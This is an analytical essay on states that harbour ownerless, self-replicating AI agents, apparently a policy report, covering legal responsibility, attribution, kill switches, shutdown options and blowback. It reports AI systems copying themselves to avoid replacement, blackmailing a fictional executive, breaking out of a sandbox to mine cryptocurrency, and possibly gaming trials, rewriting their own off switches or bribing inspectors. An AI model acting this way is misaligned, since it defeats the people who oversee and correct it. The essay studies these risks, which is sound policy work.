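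By Marques's reasoning, a government whose military agent escaped could not avoid responsibility just because nobody commands the agent any more. A host that took in someone else's agents did not deploy them, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A victim would have to rely instead on the host's duty to prevent harm from its territory.

### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

In the leading case on this duty, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage from mines without establishing who had laid them. The mines, in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors in 1946. The court ruled against Albania in 1949 because it concluded from circumstantial evidence that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court recognized that no state may knowingly allow its territory to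 be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

Albania kept a close watch on the channel, which made its ignorance hard to believe. A government may know much less about a private data center, so a victim might struggle to show that the government knew about the agents before it was notified. After that, the notice is direct evidence that it knew. In both situations, the state is responsible for its own failure to act, even if it did not order the harm.

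In 2015, UN experts agreed on a norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. The norm is voluntary, but many governments believe it reflects a binding duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states, known as due diligence. Chatham House (2026) reports that this is the position of the EU, the African Union and most states that have published their views on international law in cyberspace. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand disagree that the duty is customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

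Some likely victims have therefore weakened their own legal case against a host. The United States could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats, since neither requires proving that the host broke this rule. But it would have trouble accusing the host of violating a duty that the United States itself says is not binding. France and Switzerland would be in a stronger position, because both have said that a breach of due diligence can justify countermeasures. These are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, but that a victim may take to make the wrongdoer stop.

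Governments that accept the duty still disagree about what triggers it. According to Chatham House, it is unsettled whether the duty applies only when a state knows about the harmful activity or also when it should have known. A government that avoids learning who rents its processors would be fairly safe under the first standard but could be held responsible under the second. The duty also depends on a state's capacity, because it requires reasonable effort, not success. A poor state with few technicians might therefore have a good legal defense in saying it could not stop the activity, even though saying so is politically embarrassing.

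B could also exploit the wording of the 2015 norm, which refers to "internationally wrongful acts". Normally only states or other subjects of international law can commit these, so B might argue that agents with no state behind them cannot, and that it therefore had nothing to prevent. This argument could prolong a dispute, but it looks weak, because the experts also asked states to keep non-state actors from using their territory for such acts, and the Corfu Channel principle isn't limited to acts by states.

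Lawyers have only begun to apply these rules to AI agents. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* reasons that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. But it says that states "arguably" have to exercise care, including against malfunctions, when they allow agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. Responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, but agents can be unpredictable, so a host could claim after a first attack that it had not foreseen the harm. That claim would be harder to make after the host had received notice of several similar attacks.

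Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), who write about AI agents that defend networks, see a more basic problem because both attribution and due diligence depend on identifiable human intent. This seems right for attribution under Article 8, where someone has to give the instructions or exercise the control. The lack of such intent is less of an obstacle to a harboring claim, because the officials who read the notice and left the machines running are human and their decision is identifiable.

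*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life requires states to protect people from threats to life, even if humans have lost control of a misaligned AI system, and that this duty extends to threats that arise on one state's territory and materialize in another. The duty would cover an attack that shut down intensive care units, but not ordinary fraud.

A host that breaks any of these rules may face few direct consequences. According to Chatham House's March 2026 report, no state had ever explicitly linked a public accusation over a cyberattack to a violation of international law, and no international court had heard a dispute about one. The law would matter to a host mainly because a recognized breach gives the victims grounds for countermeasures and helps them win allies.

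### Blame for attacks by others

Once a country has a reputation for sheltering AI agents, victims are likely to suspect it whenever an AI-driven attack has no obvious author. Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as which tools they use and in what order. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) suggests that AI will make this method less reliable. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 imitated known hacking groups while attacking networks defended by other AI models. It compromised no machines in nine of ten experiments, but the traces it left matter more for identifying attackers than its success rate.

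Agents with the same training data and tools produced the same scans, login attempts and sequences of commands. *Synthetic APTs* argues that if real attackers adopt such agents, their traces will converge, and anyone with access to a suitable model could pass off an attack as another group's work. A third state could also rent machines in the host's data centers so that its attacks came from the host country.

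Suppose B's agents carry out 60 of every 100 AI-driven attacks on A, and criminals and other governments carry out the other 40. If investigators cannot tell the attacks apart and always name the most likely culprit, they will blame B for all 100. B would bear the consequences of 40 attacks from which it gained nothing, and the other attackers could deny responsibility more easily than B could.

International law offers B some protection. Some scholars would require the state where an attack originated to prove its innocence, but Chen and colleagues find that this is not the law. In court, the accuser would have to supply the evidence. Outside court, the European and Chinese members of the group disagree about whether states must meet a minimum standard of proof before they respond. No government that has published its position accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public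 accusation, so B could face sanctions based on evidence it never sees. The Chinese members warn that such secrecy raises the risk of false accusations and unjustified countermeasures.

A state that runs its own agents can check its records to see whether they carried out an attack. If they didn't, officials can at least say so privately with some confidence. A state that hosts ownerless agents may not know whether they were responsible. It could find out by recording their traffic, but records good enough to clear it of other people's attacks would also show that it knew about the attacks the agents did commit.

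## Could the host steer the agents or shut them off?

Governments have long sponsored fighters and hackers they don't fully control. They keep these proxies roughly in line by choosing whom to support, monitoring them and punishing disobedience. Most of these methods depend on the proxies being people.

### How states control rebels and hackers

*The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan 2010) analyzes foreign sponsorship of rebel groups using the economics of delegation, in which one party hires another whose work it can't fully observe. Of 285 rebel groups active since 1945, 134 had a clear or widely accepted link to a foreign government. Sponsors save money and their own soldiers' lives, but they may back a group that is incompetent or has different aims. Once armed, the group may ignore its sponsor's wishes or turn on it.

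Screening can prevent some of this. In the mid-1960s, Cuba sent Che Guevara to the Congo to help the rebel Laurent Kabila, but Guevara advised against supporting him. Three decades later, Rwanda armed Kabila anyway. After taking power, Kabila expelled his Rwandan advisers and kept arming Rwanda's enemies.

Sponsors can also embed advisers with the rebels, or learn about misconduct from civilians and aid organizations. When a group disobeys, its sponsor can cut off its supplies, expel it or arrest its leaders, as Rwanda did with the Congolese rebel Laurent Nkunda in 2009. Cutting off supplies works less well on a group with several backers. Angola's UNITA rebels had help from the United States, South Africa and other African states, so they depended less on any one backer.

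Jordan in the 1960s is the closest case to harboring. It hosted Palestinian armed groups that attacked Israel without Jordan's permission, and Israel retaliated against Jordan. The groups also set up checkpoints and collected their own taxes. After militants landed hijacked airliners in Jordan in September 1970, the government drove the groups out by force. Many of the fighters moved to Lebanon and continued attacking Israel from there.

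*Cyber Mercenaries* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of relationship between states and hackers: delegation, orchestration and "sanctioning", meaning toleration. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of the book, gives an example of each. The United States delegates work to contractors, whom it vets, supervises closely and can prosecute. Iran has orchestrated attacks by giving resources to hackers who already shared its political aims. Russia has tolerated hackers who attack only foreigners.

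If the host left ownerless agents alone, that would be a form of toleration. Supplying them with machines would look more like orchestration, but orchestration relies on shared goals, which the host and the agents may not have.

### Russia's arrangement with its ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Those based in Russia have long operated on the understanding that they won't attack targets in Russia or friendly former Soviet states. Some built the rule into their software, which checked a computer's language settings and stopped if it found Russian. *Dark Covenant*, a 2021 study by the security company Recorded Future, describes relationships between officials and criminals that rest on spoken and unspoken agreements.

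Russia's security services also recruit from the gangs, sometimes by threatening prosecution. In 2017, US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, over a break-in at Yahoo that affected 500 million accounts. According to the indictment, the officers had used Alexsey Belan, a hacker wanted by the United States, instead of arresting him.

The arrangement came under pressure in May 2021, when a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with the attackers. Within about a week, DarkSide told its partners that it was closing, citing lost servers and US pressure. In June,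 Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits to attack. In July, another gang, REvil, hit up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya, and Biden told Putin by phone that he expected Russia to act.

On January 14, 2022, the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected REvil members at the request of the United States. The FSB seized 426 million rubles and 20 luxury cars. A US official said one of the detained men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation ended. On February 25, the day after the invasion began, the Conti gang declared its support for the Russian government in a statement that Recorded Future reproduces.

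Russian courts convicted eight of the REvil suspects. In October 2024, four received between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025, four others received five years but were released for time served. A US court had sentenced a REvil hacker to more than 13 years.

Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) concludes that Russia has since moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. In September 2024, US and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange that laundered money for criminals, and of related services. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests in the same case. They had probably been watching the network for some time and acted when foreign pressure meant it was no longer worth protecting.

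Russia has taken much less action against the leaders of Conti and the related Trickbot group, several of whom are on the EU's most wanted list. In leaked chats, some of them discuss links with Russian intelligence, and Recorded Future suggests that their information makes them more useful to the state than money launderers. The chats are only anecdotal evidence that officials assigned the gangs tasks. Ransomware operators now also forbid their partners to attack the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil.

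Russia influences the gangs mainly through its power to arrest people who live there. That power didn't prevent the attack on Colonial Pipeline, but it let Moscow punish a gang afterwards and gave the others reason to be careful.

### The same controls applied to an ownerless agent

Police can't imprison an AI agent as they could a hacker. They could shut down one copy, but others could carry on elsewhere. They could still arrest people who help the agents, such as a data-center owner who rents them space or a broker who turns their cryptocurrency into cash. The Cryptex case suggests that a government can close such services quickly when it wants to. Closing them would reduce the agents' income, but it wouldn't influence whom they attack.

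The host might influence the agents' choice of targets by offering to pay for attacks on a particular rival, and an agent that needs income might accept. But an agent paid to break into a ministry in one country could go on robbing banks in another, even if the host didn't want it to. Withholding the money would do little to an agent that already covers its costs, and the payments could give investigators the evidence they lacked to link the attacks to the host.

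Loyalty reduces the need for supervision. Salehyan expects governments to prefer rebels who share their ethnicity, language or religion, partly because their aims are more likely to match. An AI agent has no nationality, but training gives it dispositions, which the host could test more thoroughly than Guevara could test Kabila. If officials could copy the agent's weights, they could run the copy through thousands of isolated trials and shelter only agents that behaved as they wished. But an agent might behave differently in a trial than in real use, and one that revises its own goals could change after passing. A host could also train the agents to favor it, but then it would be building its own agents.

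The rule against attacking home targets would be technically easy to copy, because whoever releases an agent could include it in the agent's instructions. Gangs follow the rule because they could lose their protection if they break it, and their leaders can expel a partner who does. A population of agents may have no leader who could expel an agent for breaking the rule. The host would depend on the agents' original instructions or on the agents recognizing that attacks on their host could endanger their own machines.

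The host would also find agents harder to supervise than human proxies. Officials can question a hacker or recruit an informant in a gang, but they might learn about an agent only from its network traffic, much of it encrypted. Weak states would struggle most. Salehyan expects such states to lose control of rebels more often because they are worse at monitoring and punishing them.

Control over shelter carries over best to AI agents, because every copy needs processors and electricity. Removing agents from a building would also be far easier than expelling an army, as Jordan had to do. The host could threaten to cut the power to agents that attacked the wrong victims, if it could identify them.

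### What cutting the power achieves

Cutting the power stops every copy of an agent on the affected machines but has no direct effect on copies in other countries. Suppose a population has 1,000 copies, 700 of them in country B. If B finds all 700 and cuts their power, 300 remain. If those double in number every six months, there will be 1,000 again after about ten months. If B had instead held 950 of the copies and shut them all down, recovery would take more than two years.

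Even the local copies may be hard to remove, since a thousand of them would hardly stand out in a commercial data center. If the agents rent machines under false names alongside ordinary customers, officials might have to disconnect those customers too. If an agent buys its model's output from a provider abroad, cutting the power in B would destroy only its local records.

B also could not prove that it had removed every copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifying the deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett's argument concerns governments that might agree to delete a dangerous model and would then need to convince their rivals that they had. A host would face the same difficulty, and it might not know how many copies had existed. It could invite foreign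 inspectors to a data center it had shut down, but they could confirm only that those machines were off.

### Kill switches in older malware

Some malicious software has contained a switch that stopped copies around the world. WannaCry, ransomware that the United States and the United Kingdom attribute to North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. Before encrypting a computer, each copy sent a request to an unregistered web address. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for about $11, not knowing this would activate a kill switch. Copies that could reach the address then stopped. Files that were already encrypted stayed encrypted, and variants without the switch appeared within days.

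Mozi, a network of hijacked routers and other devices, is a closer parallel to a host government's situation. Chinese police arrested its suspected creators in 2021, but the network kept running without them. In August 2023, most of its activity stopped, first in India and then in China. The security firm ESET found that someone had sent the devices an update that disabled the malware. The update was signed with the creators' private key, so ESET suspected either the creators or Chinese authorities who had forced them to cooperate.

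The arrests had not stopped Mozi, but whoever held the key could shut it down. A host that released its own agents could build in an off switch and keep the key, but a host that took in someone else's agents would have to get the key from the people who released them, if there was one.

A switch might also be less reliable in an AI agent than in ordinary malware. Copies of ordinary malware generally run the code they were given, so a flaw or command that stops one copy should stop others of the same version. An agent that can rewrite its own code might remove the switch. Even a working switch could hurt the host. If a victim found it, as Hutchins did by accident, the victim could shut down the agents without offering the host anything. If investigators traced the key to the host's intelligence service, the host would find it hard to claim that it couldn't stop the attacks.

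### Options for reaching every copy

Without an off switch, someone would have to reach the copies wherever they ran. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, considers three options the United States could use alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. It assumes the AI threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government, so even drastic measures might be justified.

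One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. The effect on computers is uncertain, since a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside tenfold. The pulses could also seriously damage the power grids people would need to respond. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

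A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the copies to spread and coordinate. Vermeer examines three ways to attempt it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the paths that data takes through their networks. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies, many of them foreign.
- **Disabling the domain name system.** This system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Many networks store copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.
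- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but much of the rest could take other routes.

None of these methods would destroy a single copy. They would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the work of the people trying to remove the agents.

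The third option is to send other software after the rogue AI. One version would multiply on the same machines and use up their computing power, while another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer regards such tools as relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be impossible to control. However, the program could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find processors wherever it could.

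The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one. It doesn't cover local measures such as cutting power to data centers, though it says these would probably work better where authorities can identify specific targets. The global options would be absurdly out of proportion for agents that steal wages or harass companies, so governments would have to remove copies of those agents country by country. A host can block removal on its own territory, but it can't remove the copies in other countries for them.

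### An end to the attacks that the host cannot sell

A government that can call off its proxies can ask for concessions in return. Salehyan argues that a target has no incentive to make concessions to a sponsor that can't rein in its rebels. Russia arrested the REvil suspects while negotiating with Washington over Ukraine and NATO, and the arrests showed how useful its cooperation might be. Recorded Future has since linked Russia's detentions and releases of cybercriminals to wider diplomatic cycles.

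Country B could not make a comparable offer about ownerless agents. It could promise to shut down the copies on its territory, but country A would want to know how much the attacks would fall and for how long. If 700 of 1,000 copies ran in B, A might get only partial relief for less than a year in return. A would also have to take B's word that no weights remained on a hard drive.

B's offer to cut the power would be worth more if other countries had already removed most of their copies. If B hosted 950 of the 1,000 copies, cutting the power would end most of the attacks, and A might give a good deal in return. B's bargaining power would depend on how well other governments, including A's, had removed the agents elsewhere. B would also face most of the pressure to act, because it hosted most of the remaining copies.

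Even then, the offer would be hard to repeat. Russia can threaten to withdraw its cooperation because it can release a hacker it has arrested, who can then go back to work. If B saved the agents' weights and restarted them when talks failed, it would be launching the attacks itself, and its legal position would be much the same as that of a state that deploys its own AI agents.

B could sell smaller things, such as access logs or permission for A's technicians to inspect a data center. These might help A trace copies in other countries. But B would have to show that it had such information, which would weaken any claim that it knew nothing about the agents.

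### More control means less deniability

The host's control over the agents depends on how many of them run on machines it can reach. How responsible a victim considers the host depends on this too.

| Where the copies run | What the host can stop | What it can still plausibly deny |
|---|---|---|
| On machines that the state supplies | All copies, unless some have left unnoticed | That it ordered the attacks |
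| Mostly in private data centers on its territory | The local copies it can find | That it ordered the attacks and, before it receives notice, that it knew about them |
| Mostly in other countries | A small share of the copies | That it ordered the attacks or could have ended them |

A host could gain more control by moving the agents into its own data centers, where it could watch their traffic and shut them down within minutes. But a victim that traced an attack to a government data center would be unlikely to accept that the government had no say in it. A host that wanted deniability would therefore keep the agents out of its data centers, which would leave it with little influence over what they did.

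Governments face a similar trade-off with human proxies. According to Mannan, governments find it more acceptable internationally to tolerate proxies than to actively support them, but Maurer recommends controlling hackers tightly to reduce the risk that they act on their own. In a related article, Maurer writes that outside pressure could make governments tighten their control, but that weak pressure might only make malicious hackers better at hiding.

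The trade-off would be worse with ownerless agents. Russia can threaten hackers with arrest because they and their families live there. This power comes from ordinary policing, so Russia doesn't have to give the hackers anything that would implicate it in their crimes. A host has no such power over agents whose copies also run elsewhere. To gain it, the host would have to make the agents depend on its machines, and each machine it provided would be further evidence of its support.

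### Could the host bargain with agents that want to survive?

If an agent wants to keep running, the host could offer it a deal: it keeps its machines as long as it attacks only approved targets and stops when told to. If agents kept such deals, the host could steer them without a kill switch and might recover its bargaining chip. Vermeer doesn't analyze persuasion or coercion but says they are probably critical parts of a wider strategy against rogue AI.

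There is little evidence that agents would respond to such an offer. In one experiment, models sometimes tried to copy themselves after learning that they would be replaced, which suggests that a threat to shut them down can influence what they do. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not try to secure their own survival. An agent with a fixed goal, such as stealing money, might still value its machines as a means to that goal. But it would break the deal whenever it expected to gain more from a forbidden theft than from keeping the machines.

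The threat is also weaker if the agent has copies elsewhere. An agent that cares about the survival of its whole population of copies may accept the loss of one data center, just as UNITA could survive losing one of its sponsors. The host could threaten the agent effectively only if most of the copies were on the host's territory.

The host would also have to know which agent had broken the deal. If agents running on the same model leave similar traces, the host may be unable to tell which one carried out an attack. It could cut the power to all of them after every violation, but agents that had kept their promises would then lose their machines too, and would have less reason to cooperate. The agents might respond by policing one another, as gang leaders police their partners, though no experiment has tested this.

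A promise from one copy might not bind the others. In Palisade Research's tests, the same Qwen model agreed to copy itself in some runs and refused in others. Copies that have run for months and have different memories could differ more. An agent that revises its own goals might also abandon a promise that an earlier version made sincerely. Still, copies with the same weights may reason alike, which could make a population of agents more predictable than a gang whose members have different interests.

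The agents would also have reasons to distrust the host. It might copy their weights, shut them down, or hand them over if a rival offered enough. Gangs in Russia face a similar risk, as the REvil arrests showed, but many have stayed because they would be in greater danger abroad. Agents might stay for the same reason once other countries had become good at removing them.

Some deals might hold, most likely when the host is the last safe refuge and the agents care about survival. But a host that instructed agents on whom to attack and when to stop could no longer truthfully deny ordering the attacks. It would also still be unable to stop a copy that broke the deal while running in another country.

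## How likely is the harm to reach the host's own networks?

Blowback is harm that the agents do to the state sheltering them. Some blowback seems very likely, because agents that attack whatever is valuable and badly defended will find such systems in the host country too. How much harm to expect is less clear. The worst malware of the past did little damage to the countries that made it, relative to the size of their economies, but it could not look for new weaknesses, earn money or change its aims.

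### How agents could harm their host

The host and its rival use much of the same software. A flaw in Windows or in a common web server exists in both countries, and an agent that exploits it in one can exploit it in the other. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to the host to do this, and ordinary malware has exploited the same flaws in multiple countries many times.

Agents may also take the host's processors. The nearest machines may belong to other customers of the same data center, a university or a ministry. There is a little evidence of AI systems taking compute without being told to. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent, described in December 2025 by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns processor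 time into money, which an ownerless agent would need. But this is a single case, and mining is a smaller step than seizing machines to run more copies.

An agent that spares its host today might begin attacking it as the agent's memory grows or as it rewrites its own instructions. This is conjecture, since nobody has publicly documented an ownerless agent over months. Drift could also make an agent milder, but if it already leaves the host alone, almost any change in its choice of victims would be worse for the host. Selection might also favor agents that attack the host, because a copy that drops the rule against domestic targets has more victims to choose from and so may earn more and multiply faster than copies that keep the rule.

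Finally, agents with money or stolen files could bribe or blackmail the officials who monitor them. An inspector who warns the agents before a raid makes the other kinds of harm harder to stop, even though the warning itself damages no network. In experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace them. There is no public case of an agent bribing or blackmailing a real official on its own initiative.

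### Malware that spread beyond its target

In June 2017, Russia's military attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It entered through software that companies in Ukraine use to file taxes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya*, and then spread from machine to machine by itself. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure probably refers to infected computers, because Ukraine bore at most $560 million of the roughly $10 billion lost worldwide. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million.

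The victims also included Russian companies, among them the oil producer Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, estimates Russia's loss at roughly $245 million. He starts with Maersk and the drug company Merck, which lost between 0.65 and 1 percent of a year's revenue. At the same rates, Rosneft and Sberbank together would have lost $880 million to $1.4 billion. Both kept their main business running, so Johansmeyer takes a fifth of the lower figure, about $180 million, and adds $65 million for 18 smaller victims.

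The one-fifth figure is a guess, as Johansmeyer more or less admits. But even three times the total would be less than 0.05 percent of Russia's output that year, and Johansmeyer concludes that the damage to Russia was too small to change its strategy. If the estimate is roughly right, Russia bore about 2.5 percent of the worldwide loss and produced about 2 percent of world output, so aiming the attack at Ukraine may not have protected Russia at all.

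Fortune (2018) reports that the Russian government denied responsibility by pointing out that Russian computers were infected too. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed Russia's military anyway.

WannaCry, the worm tied to North Korea, had spread a month earlier and done much of its damage in China, North Korea's main trading partner. The security company Kryptos Logic ran the web address that served as WannaCry's kill switch, so it could see where infected machines were connecting from. In two weeks it logged 6.26 million hits from China, 1.17 million from the United States and just over a million from Russia, according to SecurityWeek's *China, U.S. Most Affected by WannaCry Ransomware*. These figures count repeated infections of the same machines, so they overstate the number of victims.

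Chinese state media reported that a ransomware worm had infected 29,372 institutions, including 4,341 universities and other educational bodies, according to Khaosod English's *29,000 Chinese Institutions Hit by ‘Ransomware’ Cyberattack* (2017). Drivers couldn't pay by card at PetroChina's filling stations. Russia's interior ministry said the worm had infected about 1,000 of its computers, according to DW.

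In Caixin Global's *‘WannaCry’ Ransomware Hijacks China’s Schools, Government Agencies* (2017), the head of a Shanghai information-security body said that public and company computers there were not often maintained or upgraded. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia hit hardest by worldwide cyberattack* notes that outdated and unlicensed copies of Windows were widespread in Russia. A host with the same habits would have a disproportionate number of vulnerable computers.

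Stuxnet, a sabotage worm discovered in 2010, spread just as freely but did far less damage on the way. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never confirmed this. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The company traced 12,000 infections back to five organizations. The Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab instead found far more infected systems in India (86,000) and Indonesia (34,000) than in Iran, according to The Register (2010). Counts by country can be badly off because security firms mostly see their own customers' machines, as Kaspersky's research site Securelist explains.

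Most of the computers that Stuxnet reached had none of the industrial equipment it was built to sabotage, so its makers could limit the damage even though they couldn't limit the spread. But an agent that steals to pay its costs can do harm on any machine that holds something valuable.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

WannaCry and NotPetya carried a fixed set of attack methods, and a computer with the right updates was mostly safe from WannaCry. An AI agent can study each machine and try something else when an attack fails. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a worm could spread this way. The researchers built one around an openly available language model small enough to run on a single processor and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network imitated a company's, with Linux servers, Windows computers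 and connected devices such as printers.

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and no human helped the worm. On average it gained high-level control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or about 62 percent of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. It ran its model on captured machines that had suitable processors, and copies on weaker machines relied on those machines to run the model. The attacker therefore paid nothing for each additional infection.

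The researchers gave every machine a known weakness, which made it easier for the worm to spread than it would be on a real network. They also gave the worm no ability to hide, which made it easier to catch. Several experts told Live Science that copying a large model across a monitored network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. That objection is weaker if the model is small and only some of the machines need a copy. Guan and colleagues built the worm to spread, so they tested what agents can do but not whether agents would choose to do it.

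For a host, the mix of machines on its networks matters more than the success rate. In 2017, a spokeswoman for Russia's interior ministry said its key servers had escaped WannaCry because they ran Russian software. A worm that carries attacks only for Windows can't harm such servers, but an agent that looks for weaknesses in whatever it finds might. Domestic software could even be easier to attack if fewer people have searched it for flaws. The host would also have to install updates faster than agents could read the announcements. China and Russia were slow to install updates in 2017, when the ones that would have stopped WannaCry had been available for two months before it spread.

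Agents that choose their targets could also do the host less harm than a worm that spreads indiscriminately. They could check a machine's location and spare those in the host country, as some Russian ransomware does. But many companies keep their data with foreign cloud providers or have branches in the rival country. NotPetya, for example, could reach any foreign firm that filed taxes in Ukraine. An agent that judged nationality by a server's location would therefore attack some of the host's own businesses.

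### What share of the harm would the host bear?

If agents hit vulnerable machines at random, the host's share of the hits equals its share of those machines. Suppose the world has 10 million vulnerable machines, with 2 million in country A, the rival, and 300,000 in country B, the host. If the agents break into 100,000 machines a year, B suffers about 3,000 break-ins because it has 3 percent of the machines, while A suffers about 20,000.

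Targeting and isolation change how likely the agents are to hit a machine in B compared with a machine elsewhere. If w is this relative likelihood and s is B's share of the vulnerable machines, B's share of the hits is ws / (ws + 1 − s). The values of w in the table are invented to show how much B's share of the hits depends on w.

| How the agents reach machines | w | Break-ins in B | Break-ins in A for each one in B |
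|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 3,000 | 7 |
| They avoid B but make some mistakes | 0.1 | 300 | 67 |
| They are outside B, which has cut off most of its machines | 0.2 | 600 | 33 |
| They spread first through networks close to their own | 5 | 13,400 | 1.3 |

A host should worry most about the last row. Agents in a data center in B may share equipment, suppliers and administrators with other organizations in B, so those organizations could be easier to reach than any in A. Stuxnet spread mainly through local networks, and Symantec reasoned that its final target must have been close to the organizations the attackers infected first. If nearness raised w to 5, B would suffer almost as many break-ins as the rival it wanted to harass.

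The risk also depends on the host's share of vulnerable machines. Kryptos Logic counted more than five WannaCry hits in China for each one in the United States, although repeated infections in that count make the true ratio uncertain. A host in that position would suffer more break-ins than its rival even if the attacks were random.

A country can suffer many of the break-ins but little of the financial loss. Ukraine had most of NotPetya's infections but less than 6 percent of the financial loss, because a shipping company's idle ports cost far more than a small office's ruined computers. If B is poorer than A, it will probably bear a smaller share of the financial loss than of the break-ins. B's government may still care more about a break-in at its own tax office than about several in A. Russia suffered NotPetya only once, but B would face these break-ins every year for as long as the agents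 kept running.

### Pakistan and the militants next door

The calculation treats harm to the host as accidental or as a matter of convenience. But some militants have attacked states that once helped them or their allies, and Pakistan is the most discussed current example. It backed factions of the Afghan Taliban for years and, according to Middle East Eye, celebrated a strategic victory when the group retook Kabul in August 2021. Attacks in Pakistan by the Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), a separate but allied group, have risen sharply since then.

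The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) ranks countries by the impact of terrorism. Pakistan rose from ninth in 2021 to first in 2025, its first time at the top. Dawn's *Pakistan tops Global Terrorism Index with 6pc increase in terror-related deaths* (2026) reports that the index counted 1,139 deaths from terrorism there in 2025, and The Northlines reports that it attributed 637 of them to the TTP.

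Violence in Pakistan killed at least 1,415 people in the third quarter of 2026, 83 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to a Pakistani research center cited in The Friday Times' *Pakistan Violence* (2026). September had 225 armed attacks, the most in any month for 12 years. Dunya News' *Pakistan sees 66pc drop in terrorist attacks over five weeks* (2026) reports that weekly attacks had fallen from 61 to 21 by late October.

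Only part of this violence could be blowback from Pakistan's support for the Taliban. Of the 1,415 deaths, 829 were in Balochistan, where separatists with a different history do much of the fighting. The totals also include militants. Of the 545 people killed in September, 346 were militants, 103 belonged to the security forces, 81 were civilians and 15 were members of local peace committees, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Armed attacks in Pakistan reach 12-year high in September* (2026).

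Analysts disagree about how far Pakistan is responsible for the militant threat it faces. ICPS's *The Geopolitical Logic of the Ongoing Afghanistan–Pakistan War* (2026) argues that militant networks Pakistan once used and tolerated became autonomous and able to threaten it. RUSI's *Pakistan-Afghanistan Conflict and the Question of Cross-Border Terrorism* argues that Pakistan backed some of the Afghan Taliban but was always an enemy of the TTP. It also blames heavy-handed military operations and a series of failed agreements with the TTP.

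Others put more of the blame on the Afghan Taliban. South Asia Times' *Proxy, Partner, or Pawn* points out that they released TTP prisoners as soon as they took Kabul, and argues that they chose their ideological allies over their obligations to Pakistan. Dawn's *From friends to foes* (2025) cites a report that they also gave the TTP money, weapons and a safe haven.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Pakistan helped a movement whose victory gave Pakistan's own enemy a haven across the border. This fits the evidence better than the simpler account, in which militants turn on the state that shelters them. In the equivalent case for AI agents, the host would have a stable understanding with the agents in its own data centers, but altered copies abroad would then attack it after receiving tools, money or stolen passwords from those agents. The host would have strengthened those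 copies without ever having an understanding with them.

The comparison with militants is weak on motive, because militants have religious aims and grievances over military operations, and an AI agent may have neither. It is stronger on organization. Popovic (2017), in *Fragile Proxies*, argues that rebels are more likely to turn on their sponsors when they are less centralized, because weak leaders can't control the members. A population of AI agents without any leaders would be an extreme case.

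### Can a host wall itself off?

A government might reply that it could protect its own networks by separating them from everyone else's, and several governments have already partly done this. Few North Koreans can reach the global internet, and most who can use a computer can use only a domestic network. Russia has practiced running its part of the internet without foreign connections, and in December 2024 it cut parts of the North Caucasus off from many foreign sites and apps for about a day. China filters the traffic that crosses its border.

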